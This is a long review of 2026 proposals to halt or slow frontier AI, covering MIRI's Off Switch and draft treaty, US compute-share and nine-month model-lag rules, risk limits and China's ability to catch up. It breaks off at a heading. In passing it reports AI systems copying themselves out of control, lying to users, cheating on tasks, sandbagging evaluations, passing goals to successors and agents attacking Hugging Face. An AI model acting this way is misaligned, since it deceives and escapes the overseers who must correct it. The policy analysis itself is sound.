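In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), MIRI's technical governance team says it wants an international halt to frontier AI but recognises that governments do not yet want one. It therefore mainly asks them to build what it calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, to stop dangerous AI work around the world. Governments could build it without committing to use it. The team hopes that people who doubt the extinction argument will support the Off Switch anyway, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism.

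If a halt began with an emergency, such as an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control, governments would deal with that first. They would then pause frontier work for months or years while they prepared a moratorium, which could last for decades. The moratorium would end once the field had good reason to think progress could resume without a catastrophe. The halt covers deployment as well as development, so governments could switch off existing frontier systems, whereas Plan S leaves them alone.

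The team cites the treaties against biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents, but concedes that they are weaker precedents than one might hope. Countries gave up modest short-term benefits under those treaties, whereas AI will be extremely useful before it reaches the point where development has to stop. Inspectors may also find it hard to tell dangerous from harmless computing.

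In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presented a more detailed version, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the US and China. Developers may not train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). They need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and may do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took to train, but existing models stay in use.

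The agreement also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site. This limit and the training ceiling work together. Suppose that each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so that 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. The time they would need to reach the ceiling is:

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

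The same chips would take about 18 days to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore train small models in private but would need about five years to reach the forbidden level.

Developers could evade limits on AI development by training one model across many small clusters. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would therefore restrict research into distributed training, better methods for creating frontier models, alternatives to machine learning and more efficient chips. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban.

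The research limits would probably be the hardest part for governments to enforce, but a ceiling on compute does not work for long without them. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same 10^24 FLOP. Some researchers also expect the next large advance to come from published experiments with small models, which a ceiling on compute would not affect. *Restricting dangerous research* examines US government attempts to control cryptography in the twentieth century and concludes that a country has great difficulty keeping research from spreading, particularly abroad. It predicts that AI research will be even harder to contain, since news of it can reach millions of people within hours. A worldwide ban would reduce the problem of research moving abroad, but only if nearly every country joined.

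Scher and colleagues accept that a halt has to be global. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but warned that better AI or new training methods could weaken it. Governments that adopted it now might need to set lower thresholds, which the agreement allows.

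| Proposal | Existing models | New, more capable models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | Stay in use | Banned, for at least several years in the versions its authors prefer | Companies may build data centres for existing models |
| Plan S without a chip supply chain | Stay in use on fewer chips | Banned | Governments destroy chip factories and many chips |
| MIRI's halt (May 2025) | Governments may switch off dangerous ones | Banned, possibly for decades | Design left open, with chip controls as a main tool |
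| MIRI's agreement (November 2025) | Stay in use | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and monitoring above 10^22 | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites |

Some campaigners go further than any of these proposals and want governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 and permanently ban such models.

### Growth from existing models

Kokotajlo claims that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still bring change on the scale of the internet over 20 years, because people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do. He thinks they have also barely begun to build "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, or businesses that depend on it. Data centres would keep growing too. He adds that most people who picture AI progress imagine only this kind of change, with more copies of today's Claude, better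 software around it and companies that have had time to learn how to use it.

This is plausible, but Kokotajlo calls it a guess and gives no measurement of how fully companies use their current models. The 2026 evidence from AI companies is indirect. METR found that Anthropic as a whole had sped up far less than some of its employees thought they themselves had. Part of that difference may come from how the company organises its work, and over 20 years companies could reorganise without new models.

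If a freeze stopped models from improving, people would also have to keep doing the work that models do poorly. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them, though better scaffolding might close some of that gap.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats AI's capability and how much it is used as separate uncertainties, which fits Kokotajlo's point that use can grow while capability does not. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, AI progress slows and causes less disruption, but this doesn't contradict Kokotajlo, because the scenarios only run to 2030 and he is talking about two decades.

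The amount of growth also depends on the terms of the halt. Plan S permits everything Kokotajlo describes. *Article VIII* would restrict improvements in frontier methods that make AI more efficient to deploy or use, so regulators might have to decide whether a piece of scaffolding counts as such an improvement. If governments dismantled the chip supply chain, the number of copies that companies could run would eventually fall. Under any of these halts, people would still have to do the tasks that the frozen models can't. Kokotajlo therefore expects far more growth from expert-level AI, which could replace those people too.

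### The case for halting

People who prefer a halt mostly expect alignment to be harder than Plan A assumes. MIRI's team thinks solving it may take decades. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have so far failed to solve much easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking frontier models into producing forbidden output, or preventing models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. The team expects harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. It argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

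Under Plan A, expert-level AI would do much of the alignment research. Some critics reply that this research is limited by work that AI does not do well. Dozens of companies would also have to apply the best available safeguards every time, for years. Soares, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the honest result of the research would probably be advice to back away from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods.

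This argument depends on expert-level AI being either too dangerous to use or of little help. If researchers can control such AI and it speeds up their work, they lose useful years by halting before they have it. The AI Futures Project accepts this reasoning and, in a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, recommends Plan S to anyone who expects the deal to be stable and thinks that more capable AI would either do little for safety early on or add more risk than it removed.

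A ban would also be simpler to run than Plan A, under which regulators have to judge one new method after another. A critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a data set meant to make its AI smoother to use. India's regulator approves it, but academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though standard tests do not show it. They write to American regulators, who are also dealing with complaints about a biased European model and an ocean data centre that is harming fish. Under a ban, the Indian company could not have trained the new model.

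Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and easier to get right, and that a misjudgement by regulators is more likely to cause a catastrophe under Plan A. But countries that halt development will have to make the same judgements if they later resume it. A clear line early on is most valuable if regulators improve a lot during the halt, and some supporters think that improvement would take several years. They also want the halt to break the companies' momentum, so that people come to treat training a new AI as something rare and dangerous. They cite human cloning and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power as technologies that countries have held back.

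Another argument for halting is that a slowdown leaves dangerous capacity in place. Under Plan A, the world would have far more chips and would hold AI at the level of top experts for years. According to *Executive summary*, AI 2040's default forecast puts only two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence. If the deal collapsed during those years, governments might have less than two months, because developers would have more chips than the default forecast assumes. If development halted at the 2026 level, AI would be further from superintelligence and there would be no expert-level models to steal.

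Thomas Larsen, another of the plan's authors, thinks countries should build more data centres only if fast progress brings large benefits, such as staying ahead of covert projects, and if they can rely both on verification and on the destruction of chips if the deal fails. Anyone who doubts one of these conditions has a good reason to limit chips, and so to prefer the stricter variant of Plan S or a slowdown that limits chips instead of algorithms. Such doubts don't favour Plan S in its usual form, because companies could keep building data centres under it too.

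### The case for slowing

Kokotajlo worries that if AI development halted, a covert project could overtake everyone else. Under Plan A, companies that work in the open keep advancing, and governments can adjust those companies' speed to keep them ahead of any hidden project. If those companies stopped, a large hidden project might eventually build something dangerous, and no one else would have AI to match it. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in the Plan A scenario, but that estimate may not apply if everyone else has stopped.

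On the other hand, Kokotajlo thinks a covert project would probably steal much of its progress from the open ones, so he would not let the open ones go too fast. Under a halt, a covert project would have much less to steal, so his argument is strong only if the project could make substantial progress with its own ideas and whatever chips it had kept. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would leave it very few if inspectors could enforce the limit, but the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of the world's compute.

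Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that it probably would not last. His group thinks that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Lifland estimates that any deal to slow or halt AI has a 35% to 40% risk of dissolving or losing much of its force within five years, though he is very unsure of the number. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors estimate roughly a 48% risk for their own deal within ten years.

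Taken together, these estimates imply that a deal becomes safer with age. If 60% to 65% of deals survive five years and 52% survive ten, then only 13% to 20% of those that reach the fifth year fail in the next five. One possible reason is that better AI would help countries to enforce the deal. A halted world would not have that help. If its risk stayed at 35% to 40% in every five-year period, the chance of failure within ten years would be:

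1 − 0.65² ≈ 58% to 1 − 0.60² = 64%

Lifland guesses that Plan S is more likely to fail than Plan A, because better AI would allow countries to develop technologies that stabilise the deal. He is not confident, since progress could also unsettle the countries involved. Some supporters of a halt expect the opposite, because they think today's level of AI is a natural place for countries to stop and that an agreement would weaken once they had moved past it.

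If a deal is likely to fail, the work that researchers finish beforehand matters a lot. If it ended after three years, both plans would have given researchers that time, but Plan A would also have given them better AI to help with alignment and political decisions, while Plan S would have left them with the old models. Lifland says that if the risk of failure were very low, he would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer Plan S. Kokotajlo might also switch to Plan S if a halt turned out to be more feasible and more stable. He has asked many people how likely that is and thinks nobody knows, including people in Washington, who understand what politicians would accept now but not what they would accept after a few more years of AI.

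A long halt has other drawbacks. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that every year of delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented. He expects these dangers to outweigh the benefit of further delay eventually, as alignment research makes AI safer, but only after decades. He also thinks that completely stopping chips and algorithms from improving could require authoritarian-seeming measures or slower economic growth in general. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement carries some authoritarian risk but consider it smaller than the risk on the present course.

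Supporters of Plan A also hope that the wealth from expert-level AI would win public support for the deal. In the scenario, governments share this wealth through a dividend that starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033, which would give voters a strong reason to keep the deal. A halt would offer them much less. But people would need the dividend largely because Plan A takes away their work, with only 8% of Americans still employed by 2036–37 in the scenario. Frozen models would put fewer people out of work, so there would be less need for compensation. The dividend makes Plan A more stable than a halt only if expert-level AI produces as much wealth as the group expects and governments share it before the people who have lost their jobs turn against the deal.

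## Proposed US rules on compute and on the models used for research

A government can slow the AI companies on its own territory even if it can't get other countries to agree to a slowdown, and most of the leading AI companies are American. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, proposed four rules that the US could adopt alone. It appeared a week after more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked for ways to slow automated AI research. The AI Futures Project wrote the rules in about a week and calls them tentative.

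The government would start with a pause, which needs almost no preparation. It would then let training resume under a rule that sets either minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research or a minimum age for the models companies use in AI research. Finally, the government would limit each company's estimated risk of causing a catastrophe. The group thinks this would be the best rule if governments ran it well, but also the hardest to run.

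### A pause with every chip serving customers

During the pause, AI companies could use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and would leave any spare chips idle. They could not train models, run experiments or use AI agents for their own research. This is a halt, but it would apply only in the US and last only until the government could enforce a better rule. The companies would keep earning money, and auditors would not have to judge the purpose of research, because any research on the companies' chips would break the rule.

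A company could still prepare for the end of the pause by stockpiling training data and continuing to find ways to run models on fewer chips. Both would speed up progress once training resumed.

The pause would also stop safety research that needs the companies' chips. The group would like to exempt this research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capabilities research. Without an exemption, a long pause could waste the time it gained, as strict compute limits did in two of the group's tabletop exercises.

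### Minimum shares of compute

The next rule would let capability research resume with a small share of each company's compute. In the group's example, each company uses at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for all work that makes models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that work on them.

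A company could disguise research as customer service. For example, it could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm use the model to generate training data, and buy back the best results. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check compliance. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient.

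Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also improves capabilities and the company knows far more about it than a regulator does. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code, an idea inspired by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. As under Plan A, a company would then have little reason to use this compute on capabilities, since its competitors would share the benefit. Companies could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

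Publication may lead a company that wants to protect its secrets to run its safety experiments on old or simplified code, and the results may not apply to its newest models. The group would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and auditors could approve further exceptions. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. The group would raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

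*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) revised the idea in November and gave an example of how a company might divide its compute with and without a slowdown. The table shows the example's figures alongside the original rule.

| Use of compute | Example without a rule | Original rule | Example under the November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 19% | At least 70% | 51% |
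| Capability research, including customer data that companies train on | 66% | 5% | 20% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | At least 25% | 11% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | No separate share | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | No separate share | 7% |

The group assumes that safety work under the original rule would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research would in effect get 10%. For the company in the example, that is 6.6 times less than before. Its customers would immediately get 3.7 times as much compute. If the company's total compute then doubled every year, capability research would return to its old amount after about 2.7 years, and customers would by then have 24 times as much as before the rule.

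Research would slow down by less than a factor of 6.6, because researchers can't turn every extra chip into faster progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If speed is a power of compute, the exponent is:

ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Capability research would at first run about 2.6 times slower, since 6.6^0.51 ≈ 2.6. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, which implies a slowdown by a factor of 3.7. Either slowdown would shrink as the company acquired more chips.

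The group also simulated the rule in its AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median assumptions and starting the rule once AI had fully automated coding. In the simulation, most of the delay came at relatively low levels of capability. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their own version, with capability research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

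Their version relies on public disclosures. A company would record every job run on its chips, classify each by whether it helped to improve capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. This requires distinguishing capability research from safety research, which the group had earlier thought a regulator would find very difficult. Larsen and Dean try to make it easier by counting any job with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it also helps safety.

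Companies would have a strong reason to cheat. In the website version, Dean and Larsen argue that the basic audit would not be reliable under that pressure, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported spending 5% on capability research could really be spending 11%. The same error would matter much less with a limit of 15% or 20%, so the original 5% limit may be too strict to verify.

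The government would also measure how capable the models were and adjust the shares of compute if progress was too fast or too slow. The group suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index or something similar, with some tests kept private so that companies could not prepare for them. If a company trained its model to do badly on these tests, auditors could train the model on AI research tasks to reveal its hidden abilities, and use other AI systems to search the company's work for signs of the deception. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, regulators could still check the shares but would have trouble telling how they affected progress.

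*how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on a company's research compute and a progressive tax on the amount below it. The tax would give the company a reason to economise on research before it reached the cap.

The economist Li Gan questions whether extra compute for safety has to come from capability research. Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the loss of services to customers and the delay to each level of capability. In the model, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the compute is taken from serving customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each level arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer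 at each dangerous level.

Under Gan's main assumptions, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. This result is a serious challenge to a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers. However, the regulator in Gan's model cannot delay any capability for long, so the model is a poor guide to the value of a long slowdown. Taking compute from customers also leaves a 51% risk of catastrophe, which few people would accept if a longer delay could reduce it.

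### A nine-month wait before models do research

The government could restrict which models help with AI research instead of dividing up compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train new models as fast as they liked and sell them immediately, but their researchers would have to work with older ones. Amodei has since announced a much shorter waiting period at Anthropic.

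The faster AI is improving, the more the rule would hold a company back. A nine-month-old model is about 71% as able as the newest one if AI's research ability doubles every 18 months, but only one-eighth as able if it doubles every three months. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate sharply therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to have little effect.

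A simple calculation shows why this rule and fixed shares of compute gain time at different stages. In the earlier case, AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3 and so on. Suppose fixed shares make all research three times slower, and the nine-month rule prevents any doubling from taking less than nine months.

| Doubling | Full speed | Fixed shares of compute | Nine-month rule |
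|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Third | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |

Fixed shares add 24 months to the first doubling and three months to the fourth, while the nine-month rule adds nothing to the first and 7.5 months to the fourth. The AI Futures Model is much more detailed but produces the same pattern, in which the nine-month rule allows faster progress than minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

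The group considers delay most valuable late in the process, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and the design of institutions. This favours the nine-month rule, which would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get each model before the company used it for research, so the rest of society would have some time to react.

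On the other hand, time gained early is useful if companies can't yet protect their models from theft, because any stolen model would be less capable. Gaining time early is also more certain, since a government that waits for a later stage may change its mind or act too late.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but only if they did not make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that it would also be hard to decide when training ends. A company could keep training a model that was officially nine months old. The government could limit capability instead, but it would then depend on tests that companies have a reason to make their models fail.

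The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use. A company might have several generations of stronger models waiting while its researchers had experience only with the old ones. Selling the new models to the public would provide some feedback, but it would not show how the models behaved when helping to build their successors.

The group originally told governments to choose either minimum shares or the nine-month rule. Two of its members, Lifland and Dean (2026), have since compared the options in more detail in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They conclude that a cap on research compute is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has larger effects in the long run. They think the choice is close enough that supporters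 should push for whichever rule is more likely to pass. Hubinger prefers to restrict companies' use of new models on their own work.

### A limit on assessed risk

Compute and the age of models matter only because they affect the danger, so the group would eventually like the government to limit the danger directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a limit.

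Rules based on assessed risk would let a company with a convincing safety case move faster, and they would reward precautions that rules on compute ignore. For example, a company could lower its assessed risk by using models whose reasoning people can read, even if they cost ten times as much to run. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model at once instead of merely training the next one more slowly.

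The group gives an example. Suppose that at full speed, the step from the full automation of coding to top-expert-dominating AI takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Assessors believe that the US could reduce this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates that each could run an average risk of about 1% a month. Three companies that each run a 1% risk have a 97% chance of getting through the month without a takeover, so over 17 months the total risk is:

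1 − 0.97^17 ≈ 40%

The calculation therefore works for a takeoff that lasts about as long as it would at full speed. But companies would probably need more time to meet the limit. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, a monthly limit of 1% would allow a total risk of 60%, and each company would have to stay below about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The government would therefore also need to set the number of months or limit the total risk.

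A risk limit of 1% a month would be a large improvement on the group's full-speed case, which implies about 2.5% per company each month. The group acknowledges that 1% is still extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly risk of 1% is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the accident could permanently end human control of the world. The group still thinks companies might find the limit extremely hard to meet, because they would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

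The rule would depend on assessors to estimate risk numerically. METR already examines companies from the inside, but the risk report that the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. An AI takeover could happen in many small steps, and if the definition covers only an obvious takeover, the government may no longer be able to intervene by the time the definition is met.

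Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and nobody could easily prove that an estimate was biased. A hostile government could also exploit the vagueness of the estimates to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on compute would treat all companies alike. The group also doubts that monthly estimates would encourage long-term safety research. It therefore ranks the rule first only if governments carry it out well. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi also finds this rule the most interesting option, and thinks a minimum share of compute for safety could complement it.

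### Whether China would catch up

The usual objection to all four rules is that Chinese companies would not have to follow them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

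The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American companies produced less, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely.

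ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the institute calculates that distillation halves that lead. The evidence for this is thin and comes partly from distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller. ChinaTalk suspects that it is larger, because companies a few months behind can also buy the same training data much more cheaply.

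Chinese companies may soon be able to learn less from American models, even without a slowdown. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, by 90% to 99%. If such defences last, slowing American companies would do less to slow Chinese ones, but the US could also slow down for longer before losing its lead. The defences are weakest for coding agents, whose actions stay visible even when a company hides their reasoning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

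ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Parrack is more optimistic. He argues that the American advantage is mainly in chips, of which the US has about nine times as many as China, and that American companies could match Chinese research with a fraction of their compute.

The size of that fraction depends on the rule. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Under the AI Futures Project's original shares, about 10% of the American company's compute would in effect go to capability research, which equals 35% of the Chinese company's total compute. A Chinese company that spent 66% of its compute on research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would have almost twice as much for research as its American rival. If the American company used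 20% for capability research, as in the November example, the two would have about the same amount. Under the original shares, the American lead would therefore shrink much faster, and the US could keep those shares only for a limited time.

American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so a race to superhuman AI might give China the same models almost immediately. The AI Futures Project and Parrack both argue that the US should use the extra time from a slowdown to improve security. If that worked, the US could later have a larger effective lead despite moving more slowly. But the rules on compute and on older models would not themselves make companies more secure, so the government would need separate security requirements.

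The AI Futures Project accepts that the US could slow down alone by at most a year or so. If China came close to dominance, the US could speed up again. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives a reason to doubt that such a plan would ever begin. Nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that people there worry about much more than the gap between models and often mistake China's ambitions or resources for achievements. Officials who always feel that China is about to win would never start slowing, or would abandon the slowdown at the first alarming news. A government that adopted these rules would do better to decide in advance which measurements would make it speed up.

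Slowing first might also make it easier for the US to reach an agreement with China. China might adopt similar rules for its own reasons, and the US would learn how to run them before it had to negotiate. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check each other's compliance.

### Legal authority and timing

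The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown immediately, with little preparation. That may be true of the pause in practical terms, but a commenter on the project's post objects that no existing law mentions limits on compute or AI training. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law does not authorise tariffs, and the commenter expects judges to be as sceptical of other new uses. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial resources, but it is meant to increase production, and nobody has used it to slow a technology.

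Under an existing law, an agency would usually need 12 to 24 months to write a rule, which companies could then challenge in court. If Congress had to pass a new law first, the commenter expects the whole process to take four to six years. The group's forecasters gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of coding, the point by which they all want strict rules in force. They shortened their forecasts in November. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group's new estimate. A law that took six years would probably come too late for any of these dates.

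Another commenter replied that Congress can pass a law within days in an emergency, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and at the start of the Covid pandemic. The executive branch has also pressured AI companies without a specific law. An emergency could provide the votes, but Congress would have little time to work out which jobs count as capability research or when a model has finished training. Officials would have to settle these details beforehand. Partly for this reason, the group recommends trial runs of all its rules, starting with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

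Auditors would also need a legal right of access. METR could examine Anthropic only because the company allowed it, and Anthropic could withdraw that permission. One reader of the group's post compared this with banking, where the law guarantees examiners access, so they can arrive unannounced and a bank can't really refuse them. Without a similar law, a company could stop cooperating once an audit threatened to delay a training run.

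The Institute for Progress wants the government to prepare for a slowdown but not to impose one yet. Fist and Khan, who wrote its analysis, would first identify the research activities that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety research and into spreading existing AI through the economy. This resembles the minimum shares, but companies would face no restrictions if the dangerous acceleration never came. The institute worries that badly designed rules could do damage. For example, a proposed ban on AI data centres would slow research but also prevent the economic growth that more compute could bring. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks.

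OpenAI and Anthropic supported their employees' letter, but it asked for an international effort and did not commit them to any of these rules. They might also hesitate to slow down together, because competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, suggests modeling a voluntary industry agreement, with a narrow antitrust exemption, on a different part of the Defense Production Act, section 708. The companies would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to test their models, and agree on procedures for coordinated delays. This could start much sooner than a new law, but it would depend on every leading company choosing to join.

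## Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed thresholds

AI companies can also slow down before any law requires it. In the second half of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that the industry should slow down. Anthropic postponed a training run and began waiting before using new models for research. OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they have better safety tools.

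### The staff letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose text appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

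An early count by Andrew Trask found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The share was higher among senior staff. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Soon afterwards, Fist and Khan put the total at more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

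OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying the world may need to slow frontier development "at some point in the future" and offering to help the US government prepare. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

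The letter's vagueness made it easier for people who disagreed with each other to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed opposes stopping altogether. Fortune (2026) suggests that the letter may also have been written with regulators in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials raised similar concerns.

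Soares complained that the signatories were playing down the danger. The phrase "address emerging risks", for example, could refer to models that break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was necessary to get so many signatures. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but little evidence of how many would use it.

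### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

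He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he argued, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

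His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
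- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens the whole plan, since evaluators are supposed to verify the later steps.

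The third step has made less progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given China some reason to think so by also calling for tighter restrictions on the chips and chip-making equipment it can buy, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

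### What he wants in law

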